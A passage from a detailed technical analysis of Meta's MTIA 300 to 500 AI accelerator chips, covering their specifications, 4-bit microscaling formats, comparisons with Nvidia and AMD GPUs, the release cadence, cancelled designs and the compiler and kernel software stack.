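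Meta's largest recommendation models are also much bigger than the 150-billion-parameter model it tested. At two bytes per parameter, that model takes up 300 GB, which would fit in the memory of two MTIA 300s, though training needs additional space. GEM has trillions of embedding parameters, and Meta trains it on thousands of GPUs. Software can reduce the communication problem at that scale. Zhang and colleagues use two-dimensional parallelism, which gives each group of GPUs its own copy of the embedding tables so that the AllToAll stays within the group. With this method, training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to about 4,000. Bland and colleagues recorded two MTIA 300 training jobs, the larger of which used 256 chips.

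## How do MTIA 400, 450 and 500 adapt the design to generative AI?

MTIA 300 already had fast memory, a built-in network and separate communication engines, all of which language models can use. Its arithmetic was comparatively slow because, as Bland and colleagues explain, Meta optimised the chip for recommendation and put memory and networking first. Generative models need much more arithmetic, especially to process prompts. Meta kept the basic design for MTIA 400 but made its arithmetic five times as fast. For MTIA 450 and 500, it concentrated on memory bandwidth, which limits decode, and on 4-bit arithmetic.

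The specifications below are Meta's own figures, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs*. Speeds are in quadrillions of operations per second (PFLOPS). BF16 is a 16-bit number format with a wider range than FP16 but less precision.

| Chip | Compute chiplets | Thermal design power | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth | BF16 speed | FP8 and MX8 speed | MX4 speed |
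|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 1 | 800 W | 216 GB | 6.1 TB/s | 0.6 | 1.2 | – |
| MTIA 400 | 2 | 1,200 W | 288 GB | 9.2 TB/s | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| MTIA 450 | 2 | 1,400 W | 288 GB | 18.4 TB/s | 3.5 | 7 | 21 |
| MTIA 500 | 4 (smaller) | 1,700 W | 384–512 GB | 27.6 TB/s | 5 | 10 | 30 |

MTIA 400, 450 and 500 have the same network specifications. Each works in a scale-up domain of 72 chips, up from 16 for MTIA 300. A chip can send 1.2 TB/s within its domain and 100 GB/s beyond it.

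### The MX formats

A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The 4-bit format FP4 has so few bits for both that it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. If all the weights in a layer were between -0.1 and 0.1, rounding them to these values would turn them all into zero.

Microscaling (MX) formats avoid this by giving each block of numbers a shared exponent. According to heise online's *Meta's AI accelerators to overtake Nvidia & Co. in 2027*, Meta's MX4 is one of the microscaling formats of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes common hardware designs. In the 8-bit version, described in indianspeedster's blog post *MXFP8*, 32 numbers share one 8-bit scale that is always a power of two. The 4-bit version works the same way.

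Suppose a block contained only four numbers: 0.3, −0.7, 1.4 and 0.05. The software first finds the largest, 1.4, and chooses a scale that brings it close to the top of the FP4 range. Here the scale is 1/4, or 2 to the power of −2. It then divides each number by the scale and rounds the result:

| Original number | Divided by 1/4 | Nearest FP4 value | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
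| −0.7 | −2.8 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 1.4 | 5.6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The chip stores the four FP4 values and the exponent −2. The larger numbers are roughly right when decoded, but the smallest becomes zero. An unusually large number would cause more error: if the block contained 22 instead of 1.4, the scale would be 4 and the other three numbers would all become zero. Each scale covers only 32 numbers, which limits how far this error spreads, whereas the INT8 method on MTIA 200 used one scale for a whole row of a matrix.

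To combine a block of weights with a block of inputs, the chip multiplies the pairs of 4-bit values, adds up the products, and applies the two shared exponents only once, at the end.

A block of 32 MX4 numbers takes up 17 bytes including the scale, or 4.25 bits per number. A language model with 70 billion parameters shrinks from 140 GB in BF16 to 72 GB in MX8 and 37 GB in MX4. MTIA 400 takes about 15, 8 and 4 milliseconds to read the model in these formats, so shorter formats speed up decode even when the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

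ServeTheHome's report on Meta's Hot Chips talk also mentions an 8-bit variant for training, with blocks of 16 by 16 numbers. Training uses many matrices twice, the second time with rows and columns swapped. A square block contains the same numbers after the swap, so it can keep its scale. This is presumably why Meta chose the shape.

### MTIA 400: more arithmetic and 72 connected chips

MTIA 400 has five chiplets and eight stacks of HBM3E. Two compute chiplets sit in the middle, with the memory along their sides and two network chiplets below them. The fifth chiplet, above the compute chiplets, handles the PCIe connection to the CPU.

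Each compute chiplet has a grid of 8 by 6 PEs and a spare row, according to ServeTheHome. The two chiplets together have 96 working PEs, a third more than MTIA 300. Most of the fivefold increase in speed therefore comes from faster PEs, each of which does about 3.75 times as much arithmetic per second. Meta did this partly by adding multiplication circuits to the dot product engine. Another circuit in each PE, the special function unit, calculates nonlinear functions and converts numbers between formats. It can also collect 64 numbers from scattered addresses in one clock cycle.

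Meta still wanted the chip to run recommendation models, so it added two types of embedding cache. One, the host embedding cache, keeps the most frequently used parts of the embedding tables close to the accelerator, so the complete tables can stay in the server CPU's memory. The SRAM cache on MTIA 200 already benefited from some parts of the tables being used more often than others.

At Hot Chips, Meta said MTIA 400 has over 15 times the FP16 speed, 46 times the DRAM bandwidth and 5 times the SRAM bandwidth of MTIA 200, its previous inference chip, according to ServeTheHome. DRAM here means the main memory, which is LPDDR5 on the old chip and HBM on the new one. The FP16 ratio is slightly conservative, since 3 PFLOPS is about 17 times the 177 TFLOPS of MTIA 200. The DRAM ratio fits the HBM bandwidth of 9.4 TB/s that Meta gave in the talk, whereas the 9.2 TB/s in its March specifications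 would make it 45. Meta may have raised the memory speed by about 2% in between.

MTIA 400 draws up to 1,200 watts, 14 times as much as MTIA 200, so its FP16 speed per watt is only about 20% higher, but its DRAM bandwidth per watt is about 3.2 times as high. The move to HBM brought most of the efficiency gain between the two chips, at least for models that use 16-bit numbers.

Meta's engineers also have less need to keep data in SRAM on MTIA 400. If the fivefold increase refers to the shared SRAM, that memory now supplies about 13.5 TB/s, less than 1.5 times as much as the HBM, compared with 13 times on MTIA 200. A model whose activations overflow the SRAM would therefore lose much less speed than on MTIA 200.

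The other major change is the number of chips that can work closely together. Four MTIA 400s share a tray, and a rack holds 72 chips, all connected through switches. A language model with a trillion parameters takes up about 531 GB in MX4, too much for one chip. Spread over the rack, it would fill less than 3% of the combined 20.7 TB of memory and leave the rest for KV caches. The 72 chips could read the whole model in 0.8 milliseconds if they did not have to wait for one another.

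The chips do have to wait for data, particularly with mixture-of-experts models. If the 72 chips in a rack shared DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts per layer, each would hold three or four. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the data for every token would have to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back. With 72 MTIA 300s, whose scale-up domain has only 16 chips, about 78% of these transfers would use the slower links between racks if the model chose its experts evenly. With MTIA 400, all of them can use the fast links.

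In its post on MTIA 300, Meta expects communication for inference to involve smaller and more frequent messages as models reason for longer and handle longer texts. MTIA 400 has improved versions of MTIA 300's message engines to handle these messages. Its scale-out bandwidth is half that of MTIA 300. Meta says it gave MTIA 300 more because of that chip's small scale-up domain and the needs of recommendation models.

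The accelerators in a full rack can together draw 86 kilowatts, compared with 6 kilowatts for the same number of MTIA 200s. This much heat requires liquid cooling. For older data centres without the necessary pipes, Meta designed a version that uses equipment in neighbouring racks to transfer the heat from the liquid to the air.

### MTIA 450: faster memory and help with attention

MTIA 450 has twice the memory bandwidth of MTIA 400 but the same capacity. heise online suggests that Meta switched to a newer generation of HBM, possibly HBM4. In decode with small batches, doubling the bandwidth nearly doubles the number of tokens per second.

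From MTIA 400 to MTIA 450, arithmetic speed in BF16 and FP8 rose by 17%, in line with power, while MX4 speed rose by 75%. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, as it does on MTIA 400. On MTIA 450, MX4 is three times as fast as FP8 and six times as fast as BF16. Meta wanted the extra speed for the experts, which contain most of the weights in mixture-of-experts models.

Some parts of a model tolerate rounding better than others, so engineers might store weights in 4 bits but keep activations in 8. If the hardware can only multiply numbers in the same format, software must first convert one set, which takes time. MTIA 450 can combine different short formats directly. Meta also added its own number formats, which it says preserve model quality and take up little space on the chip, but it has not described how they work.

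The other new circuits speed up attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with earlier ones. The comparison produces a score for each earlier token, and the softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model uses these shares to combine the tokens' values.

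Softmax has become a bottleneck because matrix multiplication has sped up so much. In a typical model, whose keys and values each have 128 numbers per attention head, every attention score requires about 512 multiplications and additions but only one exponential. The dot product engines do the multiplications and additions but cannot calculate exponentials. To keep up with MTIA 400's peak FP8 speed, the rest of the chip would have to calculate nearly 12 trillion exponentials per second. Otherwise, the dot product engines would have to wait. This mainly affects prefill, because decode is usually limited by memory speed instead.

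FlashAttention, a widely used method for calculating attention, processes the scores in small blocks and keeps a running total, so the chip never has to write the full table of scores to its main memory. Removing that memory traffic means the exponentials take up a larger share of the remaining time. Meta says the new hardware relieves both the softmax and FlashAttention bottlenecks, but gives no figure for the improvement.

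Meta runs language models on MTIA with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving them. A plug-in replaces vLLM's standard code for attention and other important operations with versions for MTIA. The chips can then use vLLM's existing features, such as continuous batching, which adds a new request to a batch as soon as another finishes. vLLM can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, which would let Meta use different MTIA generations for the two stages, though Meta has not announced plans to do so.

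### MTIA 500: more memory and smaller compute chiplets

Compared with MTIA 450, MTIA 500 has 50% more memory bandwidth, 43% higher MX4 speed and up to 78% more memory, and it uses 21% more power. Meta has not settled on the memory capacity and gives a range of 384 to 512 GB.

The extra memory lets each chip serve more users or longer conversations. A decode step reads the weights and the KV caches, which together can fill most of the memory. Reading the full memory takes 31 milliseconds on MTIA 400 and 16 on MTIA 450. On MTIA 500 it takes 14 milliseconds with 384 GB and 19 with 512 GB. With 512 GB, Meta would use the additional bandwidth to serve more requests at a similar speed rather than to answer faster.

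Meta divided the arithmetic among four compute chiplets, arranged two by two, instead of two larger ones. Smaller dies usually waste less silicon. If a wafer had one defect per 10 square centimetres on average, about 45% of dies measuring 8 square centimetres would have no defects, compared with 67% of dies half that size. Meta has not published the size of its chiplets, and its spare PEs already make some faulty dies usable, so the benefit may be smaller in practice. The disadvantage of splitting a chip is that more data has to move between dies.

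Scale-up bandwidth stays at 1.2 TB/s from MTIA 400 to MTIA 500, while memory bandwidth triples. Each MTIA 400 can read its own memory about 8 times as fast as it can exchange data with other chips. For MTIA 500, the ratio is 23. Communication could therefore take up a larger share of the time for models spread over many chips. Meta may still change the network. Its March specifications list 72 chips per scale-up domain for MTIA 500, but ServeTheHome's account of the August talk links the chip to an industry trend towards larger domains.

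### The 25-fold increase

Meta's headline figure for the four chips is a 25-fold increase in arithmetic speed from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500. It compares MTIA 500's 30 PFLOPS in MX4 with MTIA 300's 1.2 PFLOPS in MX8, which are different number formats. Meta's post states both formats, but The Decoder repeated the figure without them.

In the same format, whether FP8 or BF16, the increase is 8.3-fold. The remaining factor of three comes from using shorter numbers. MTIA 500 also draws 2.1 times as much power, so its FP8 speed per watt is 3.9 times that of MTIA 300. MTIA 400 accounts for most of this:

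| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion FP8 operations per second per watt | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

The starting point flatters the result as well, because Meta had deliberately given MTIA 300 little arithmetic for its size.

A model that moved from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500 could in theory run its matrix multiplications 25 times as fast if it also switched to MX4, which MTIA 300 does not support. It would have to tolerate 4-bit rounding and use batches large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Decode with small batches depends on memory bandwidth, which rose 4.5-fold. Switching the weights from MX8 to MX4 also nearly halves the data to read, so small-batch decode would be about nine times as fast.

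Most models on MTIA 200 stayed in FP16, which is a reason for caution about lower-precision formats. Language models may adapt better to 4 bits than recommendation models did to 8, particularly when each small block of values has its own scale. Meta has not published the accuracy of its models in MX4.

### Memory bandwidth per operation

The chips' changing priorities are easiest to see in the ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed. The table shows how many bytes each chip can read in the time it takes to perform 1,000 operations:

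| Chip | Bytes per 1,000 FP8 operations | Bytes per 1,000 MX4 operations |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 5.1 | – |
| MTIA 400 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| MTIA 450 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| MTIA 500 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The ratio of memory bandwidth to FP8 compute fell by 70% from MTIA 300 to MTIA 400. MTIA 300 needed a high ratio because training recommendation models involves many embedding lookups and little arithmetic. MTIA 400 was the first MTIA chip that Meta designed to match commercial products in raw performance, and it had to handle all kinds of work, including prefill and the training of generative models. Prefill and training both reuse each weight for many tokens, so they need more arithmetic per byte read from memory.

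The ratio of bandwidth to compute rose again when Meta began designing specifically for generative inference. It did not return to its earlier level, because MTIA 450 and 500 also have to process prompts and large batches. In MX4, the ratio barely changed, since Meta raised 4-bit speed almost as quickly as bandwidth. How much the later chips favour decode therefore depends on the number format they use.

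Cost is another reason for specialising in inference. In an interview reported by 杨 in *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*, Yee Jiun Song, a vice president of engineering at Meta, said that the company had cancelled Olympus, a planned chip for both training and inference. Song argued that if such a chip cost about 30% more, the price would be unacceptable across several gigawatts of data centres. Meta also decided not to compete for the fastest responses, and said its HBM chips were intended for general inference.

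### How competitive are the specifications?

In March 2026, Meta called MTIA 400's performance "competitive with leading commercial products". The best-known of these was Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in its GB300 servers. Nvidia has since released Blackwell Ultra's successor, Rubin.

Comparing them requires some care with sparsity (skipping zeros), which can double a chip's advertised speed. Nvidia lists 720 PFLOPS in FP8 for a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, or 10 per GPU. SuperX's *NVIDIA GB300*, a server seller's product page, specifies that this number assumes sparsity, so the ordinary or "dense" speed is about 5. Rubin's often-quoted 50 PFLOPS in FP4 also assumes sparsity, and Nvidia gives a dense speed of 35. The table uses dense speeds for both GPUs:

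| | MTIA 400 | Blackwell Ultra | MTIA 450 | Rubin | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 384–512 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 9.2 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 18.4 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 27.6 TB/s |
| BF16, PFLOPS | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| FP8, PFLOPS | 6 | 5 | 7 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 4-bit, PFLOPS | 12 | 15 | 21 | 35 | 30 |

Meta does not specify in its published table whether its own chips' speeds are dense, but they probably are. Meta said MTIA 400 had over 15 times the FP16 speed of MTIA 200, and MTIA 400's 3 PFLOPS is 17 times MTIA 200's dense speed but only 8.5 times its speed with sparsity. If Meta had instead compared a sparse figure for MTIA 400 with a dense one for MTIA 200, MTIA 400 would be about 40% slower than Blackwell Ultra in FP8.

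Assuming the figures are for dense computation, the claim was fair in March. MTIA 400 has 15% more bandwidth than Blackwell Ultra, is 20% faster in BF16 and FP8, and uses 1,200 watts instead of 1,400. It is 20% slower in 4-bit arithmetic. xpu.pub's *Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development* (2026) concludes that MTIA 400 also beats Blackwell in FP4, which cannot refer to the Ultra version. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, confirms that Ultra's improvements over the original Blackwell are in FP4 and memory.

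AMD's MI350 GPUs also have 288 GB of memory. Wccftech reports that AMD claims 20 PFLOPS in FP4 for them, well above MTIA 400's figure, though AMD's number may assume sparsity.

Nvidia had planned to start production shipments of Rubin in the autumn, and by late October it listed Rubin systems as available. Rubin has about twice the memory bandwidth of MTIA 400 and almost three times the FP8 and FP4 speed, so MTIA 400 no longer matches the leading GPU. MTIA 400 can still be good value if it is cheap enough.

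Meta expects to deploy MTIA 450 in the first half of 2027. In March, its planned memory bandwidth of 18.4 TB/s was 2.3 times that of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, but Nvidia's Rubin now has about 4% more, at 19.2 TB/s. Nvidia lowered Rubin's figure from the 22 TB/s in an earlier specification reproduced by Wccftech. Rubin is also 2.5 times as fast as MTIA 450 in FP8 and 1.7 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic, so it should process prompts faster. Decode in small batches should run at a similar speed on both chips because their bandwidth is similar.

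MTIA 500, due at the end of 2027, has 44% more bandwidth than Rubin and at least a third more memory, but by then it may be competing with Rubin Ultra. According to Lockwood's summary of Nvidia's 2025 announcement, Rubin Ultra has four large dies, 1 TB of HBM4E and 100 PFLOPS of FP4 compute, and should arrive in the second half of 2027. The bandwidth listed for a full system works out at about 32 TB/s per GPU, once an apparent error in the units is corrected. Nvidia may have changed these plans since. A GPU of that size will cost more and draw more power than an ordinary Rubin, so MTIA 500 could be worse on every specification and still be cheaper per token.

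AMD's next GPU series, the MI450, is another competitor. *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, July 2026) judged the full version competitive with Rubin. The MI455X, a model in the series, can exchange 1.8 TB/s with other GPUs in each direction, according to ServeTheHome. That is 50% more than the new MTIA chips. If Nvidia's totals of 3 TB/s for Rubin and 1.8 TB/s for Blackwell Ultra count both directions, as its link figures usually do, those chips reach about 1.5 and 0.9 TB/s in each direction.

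Meta has ordered a version of the MI450 with half the compute silicon and half the memory stacks. Ma and colleagues say Meta intends to use it for recommendation, and they expect Meta's generative AI researchers to prefer Rubin. Within Meta, MTIA 450 and 500 are therefore likely to compete mainly with Nvidia's chips.

Google and Microsoft design chips mainly for their own data centres, as Meta does. Google's Ironwood reaches 4.6 PFLOPS in FP8, according to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), so MTIA 400 is about 30% faster and MTIA 500 more than twice as fast. But Ironwood is no longer Google's newest design. The website remio reports that in April 2026 Google announced TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Microsoft's Maia 200 is closer in purpose to MTIA 450 than to MTIA 400, since Microsoft also built it for inference.

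Meta's chips differ most clearly from Nvidia's in their ratio of memory bandwidth to compute. Blackwell Ultra can read 1.6 bytes from memory per 1,000 FP8 operations, about the same as MTIA 400, but Rubin can read only 1.1. MTIA 450 and 500 have about two and a half times as much bandwidth relative to compute as Rubin, which supports Meta's claim that it put inference first.

### Specifications and measured performance

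All these comparisons use peak speeds, and real models often fall far short of them, as they did on MTIA 100. The published material on MTIA 400, 450 and 500 includes no measurement of how many tokens per second the chips generate, how long users wait, or what a million tokens cost.

Nvidia does publish such figures, and claims that a Rubin rack generates up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a rack of the original Blackwell GPUs when running Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model, with prompts and answers of stated lengths. Nvidia says these results are subject to change, and they may reflect a favourable case. The claimed gain is still much larger than the 2.4-fold increase in memory bandwidth or the 3.5-fold increase in FP8 speed. Networking, number formats and software can affect the result as much as the specifications in the table above.

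The first test results for MTIA 450 are encouraging but limited. Meta received 12 samples from TSMC on September 1, 2026. *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that their performance was within 2 to 3% of Meta's simulations and that engineers immediately ran models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on them. The chip therefore works much as its designers intended, but these results don't show whether it outperforms a GPU. Song said that months of debugging and tuning remained.

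Reports of the same interview differ on how strong a claim Song made. 杨 writes that Meta's chips run AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia currently ships. *Meta:明年上半年將部署AI晶片Arke*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reports that Meta expects this advantage in performance per watt and per dollar. The second version is more plausible because Meta had received the chip only two weeks earlier.

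The claim about power is believable from the specifications, at least against Blackwell Ultra. MTIA 450 and Blackwell Ultra both have a thermal design power of 1,400 watts, but MTIA 450 has 2.3 times the bandwidth and 1.4 times the FP8 and 4-bit speed. Rubin is harder to beat, and Nvidia had not yet begun its main shipments of Rubin when Song spoke. The claim about cost can't be checked without the chips' prices.

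No independent benchmark of MTIA 400, 450 or 500 appears to be public. Outsiders cannot buy the chips, so a tester would need Meta's cooperation. Nvidia's customers can measure its GPUs, and SemiAnalysis includes the GB300 rack in InferenceX, its public comparison of inference hardware. Meta could settle much of the uncertainty by running the same open model on MTIA and on GPUs and publishing the speed, power and cost. It has already compared MTIA 200 with GPUs on its own recommendation models.

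## How can Meta bring out a chip every six months?

Meta takes longer than six months to design a chip, but it works on several at once, and each new chip reuses parts of the previous one, including the rack that holds it. By the published dates, the four new chips will enter service at least seven months apart on average. That is slower than the "roughly every six months" in Meta's roadmap, but most chip companies leave a year or more between chips (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta to put AI chip into production in September*).

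### Several chips at once

The schedule is meant to solve the problem of forecasting which models a chip will have to run, since models can change a lot in the two years it often takes to bring a chip from design to production, as happened with MTIA 200 and language models.

Overlapping projects shorten the wait for new features. Suppose each chip takes two years to develop, engineers cannot add features after a project starts, and each project begins when the last one ends. If researchers publish a new technique just after a project starts, a chip that supports it takes four years, because the current chip takes two years and the next takes another two. If a new project starts every six months, the longest wait is two and a half years, even though each chip still takes two. If reusing older parts also cuts development to one year, the longest wait falls to a year and a half.

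If each chip took two years to develop, Meta would need four projects under way at any time to release one every six months. It was close to this in September 2026. MTIA 400 was probably about to enter production, the first samples of MTIA 450 had just arrived from TSMC, and engineers were finishing the design of MTIA 500. Meta was also planning later chips, which 杨 reports will concentrate on speed and throughput, possibly using optical fibre.

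The disadvantage is that engineers learn less from one chip before they finish the next. Meta received its MTIA 450 samples on September 1 and expected to complete the design of MTIA 500 about six weeks later. Six weeks might be long enough to find a serious fault, but Meta will not deploy MTIA 450 in its data centres until 2027. The designers of MTIA 500 could therefore draw on MTIA 450's design and first test results, but not on experience of running it at scale.

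### Reusing chiplets and racks

Meta attributes its speed to modular design. Because engineers can upgrade each chiplet separately, they can make improvements "in months rather than years". They can also choose a different manufacturing process for each chiplet, as they did for MTIA 300, and reserve the newest and most expensive process for the parts that benefit from it.

The specifications suggest that Meta can reuse some parts more easily than others. MTIA 400 and 500 both have two network chiplets, and network speeds are the same on MTIA 400, 450 and 500. Meta could therefore use one network chiplet design for all three, though it has not confirmed this. The compute chiplets are the most complex part of the chip, and Meta has had to redesign them for each generation, although it can start from the previous PE. MTIA 400 has much faster PEs than MTIA 300, MTIA 450 has new circuits for attention,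 and MTIA 500 has smaller dies.

MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also share one chassis, rack and network. A new rack design would need its own work on power, cooling and cabling, and technicians would have to learn to install and repair it. With a common rack, Meta can do most of this once and put each new chip in the same space.

A rack of 72 accelerators takes up the same space with each chip, but it can draw 86 kilowatts with MTIA 400 and 122 kilowatts with MTIA 500. A data centre with just enough electricity and cooling for MTIA 400 would need more of both for MTIA 500, or would have to run fewer racks. TechInsights' *Server Architecture Trends* (2026) lists "disciplined power scaling" among the things Meta is betting on, along with chiplets and stable workloads. Stable workloads matter because a common network suits all three chips only if future models still work well on groups of 72 accelerators.

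Frequent releases also spread the cost of each design over fewer chips. A hypothetical $300 million design would add $1,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 300,000, but $2,000 in a run of 150,000. Meta argues that the savings from better-optimised chips can offset the cost of developing several generations. It has not published figures for the savings or the development costs.

### From the laboratory to the data centre

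Meta announced all four chips on the same day, so the intervals between them depend on later milestones. The table combines Meta's roadmap with press reports:

| Chip | Code name | Testing | Production and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Not published | Small test deployment by March 2025 | In production by March 2026 |
| MTIA 400 | Iris, almost certainly | Laboratory tests finished by March 2026 | Production planned from September 2026 |
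| MTIA 450 | Arke | First 12 samples on September 1, 2026 | Deployment in the first half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Astrid | Design due for completion around October 2026 | Deployment at the end of 2027 |

The name Iris comes from an internal memo that Paul and colleagues saw in July 2026. They report that Iris is one of the four chips announced in March but do not say which. Only MTIA 400 fits. MTIA 300 was already in production in March, Abdullahi identifies MTIA 450 as Arke, and 杨 identifies MTIA 500 as Astrid. The last two also could not have completed their tests by July, since MTIA 450 did not arrive until September and the design of MTIA 500 was unfinished.

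According to the memo, testing Iris took only six weeks and revealed no major problems. Paul and colleagues took this as a sign of momentum in a programme that had "floundered" for more than five years. Yet Meta had finished lab tests of MTIA 400 by March 11 and did not plan to start production until September. It may have needed the time to prepare its software or to secure components during the memory shortage that the same article describes. Meta declined to comment on the memo, and no later report appears to confirm that production began on schedule.

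The dates for the other two chips are from September. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) gives the same schedule for Astrid as 杨, although it wrongly describes Arke as a training chip. Meta's March plan was to deploy MTIA 450 in "early 2027" and MTIA 500 sometime in 2027. The newer dates still fit that plan, but deploying MTIA 500 at the very end of the year leaves no room for delay.

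These milestones give three ways to check the six-month claim:

- **From first to last.** MTIA 300 was in production by March 2026, and MTIA 500 is due in data centres around December 2027. That makes three intervals in at least 21 months, or seven months each. If MTIA 300 entered production before March, the average is longer.
- **Between samples.** If the six weeks of testing ended by March 11, Meta had MTIA 400 samples by late January 2026. The MTIA 450 samples arrived at least seven months later.
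- **Between the last two chips.** If Meta deploys MTIA 450 in June 2027, MTIA 500 will follow six months later. If it deploys MTIA 450 in January, the interval will be eleven months.

Meta's pace has therefore increased, but "roughly every six months" is the optimistic end of the range. Most of the evidence is also based on plans. When Meta made the claim, only MTIA 300 of the four chips was in production, and it came almost two years after Meta announced MTIA 200.

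### Cancelled designs

Meta has also abandoned some chips, which a release schedule doesn't show. It cancelled the wide rollout of its first inference chip in 2022, as Joshi also reports. TechPowerUp, summarising Reuters in March 2025, noted that Meta had once scrapped a chip at about the stage its new training chip had then reached. The scrapped chip was probably the same inference chip.

Olympus is the most ambitious design that Meta is known to have cancelled. In February 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta had dropped the chip, its most advanced for training, because of design problems. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks*, adds that Meta was switching to a simpler version. Meta published its roadmap of four chips a few weeks later. Molla, in *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping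 training chip*, points out that Meta had meanwhile signed deals for chips from Nvidia and AMD.

Olympus would have worked differently from MTIA. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Olympus was going to use technology from Rivos, a chip start-up that Meta had bought. In Rivos's design, as in Nvidia's GPUs, many threads follow the same instructions, each with its own data. This would have made Olympus easier for engineers used to GPUs to program. SemiAnalysis attributes the cancellation to an overambitious system and package design and software that was far from ready.

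Yee Jiun Song said Meta had planned Olympus for 2028 or 2029, and in his September interview he gave cost as a reason for canceling it. The Information and SemiAnalysis both reported engineering problems. Both explanations could be true, because a complicated package raises the price as well as the technical risk, but Song had an interest in presenting the cancellation as a business decision.

According to a less reliable report by the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, Meta abandoned a version of a "second-generation training chip" called Iris before starting on Olympus. The generation number fits MTIA 400, since press reports call MTIA 450 the third generation and MTIA 500 the fourth. If the report is accurate, Meta may have dropped an earlier version of the design and kept the name for its replacement. KOCPC also reports doubts within Meta about whether it could match Nvidia, partly because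 of the design's complexity and long development time.

Cancelling Olympus did not delay the four announced chips, which were all due before it, but it does show the limits of the method. Meta has released chips quickly when each was a modest change from the last, but it gave up on the one that needed a new architecture, new packaging and new software at once.

### From KNYFE to Triton

New chips also help only if engineers can move their models to them in time. According to the memo that Paul and colleagues saw, adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time". Nvidia and AMD supply software with their GPUs, but Meta has to write much of the software for MTIA itself.

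An accelerator runs a model as a series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation or a few. Engineers write models in PyTorch without choosing the kernels, so other software has to translate between the two. Meta has replaced much of this software since 2023:

| Task | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising the whole model | Meta's own compiler for FX, a PyTorch format that represents a model as a graph of operations | PyTorch 2's TorchInductor compiler, adapted for MTIA and still using FX |
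| Writing kernels | C++ and KNYFE, a language made for MTIA | Triton and C++ |
| Serving language models | – | vLLM with an MTIA plug-in |

Zhu and colleagues report that KNYFE gave programmers direct control over MTIA's memory and data transfers, and that its kernels were as fast as expert C++ code. But Meta abandoned it for Triton because its unfamiliar syntax put off all but the most experienced engineers and its kernels could not run on GPUs.

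*KernelEvolve* reports that Meta has more than 8,000 Triton kernels, more than it has in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A Triton compiler for MTIA lets Meta try this existing code on its own chips. The number of model types using Triton on MTIA tripled between the first and second quarters of 2025, according to Zhu and colleagues.

The lower layers of the software are also the same for every chip generation. A runtime program assigns memory and starts each kernel. It runs on top of a driver and firmware written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The driver runs as an ordinary program, not as part of the Linux operating system.

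### One model's path to the chip

Suppose a model contains a layer normalisation followed by a sigmoid function, which turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues note that this pair is common in Meta's production models. It reaches the PEs as follows:

1. An engineer calls `torch.compile`, a standard PyTorch command. PyTorch records the model's operations and the data that passes between them as an FX graph.
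2. TorchInductor finds that the sigmoid can use each normalised value immediately, and fuses the two operations into one kernel. For the normalisation, it starts from a template that Meta has already optimised for MTIA.
3. TorchInductor estimates whether the kernel will fit in a PE of MTIA 200, which has 384 KB of local memory and 15 circular buffers. If it needs too much space, TorchInductor fuses fewer operations or divides the data into smaller blocks.
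4. TorchInductor writes the kernel in Triton.
5. Meta's Triton compiler assigns each part of the kernel to the hardware. Regular memory accesses become block transfers by the fabric interface, and common calculations go to the SIMD engine. The RISC-V vector core does whatever the fixed-function units cannot.
6. The compiler allocates circular buffers with room for several blocks where possible, so that the PE can fetch one block while it processes another. It also divides the commands between the PE's two cores.
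7. Clang, a widely used open-source compiler, turns the result into machine code for the RISC-V cores.
8. The runtime starts the kernel, and the 64 PEs divide the blocks between them.

Fusion saves memory traffic. For example, a table of 4,000 by 1,000 FP16 numbers takes up 8 MB. Two separate kernels would each read and write the whole table, for 32 MB of traffic. The fused kernel reads and writes it only once, for 16 MB.

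Zhu and colleagues tested these automatically written kernels by training a recommendation model. The kernels were 31% faster in total than the handwritten ones they replaced, and each combined 3.9 operations on average. The whole model ran only 4% faster. Matrix multiplications and normalisations still used handwritten code, and the new kernels made up 22% of the remaining time in the compiled parts of the model.

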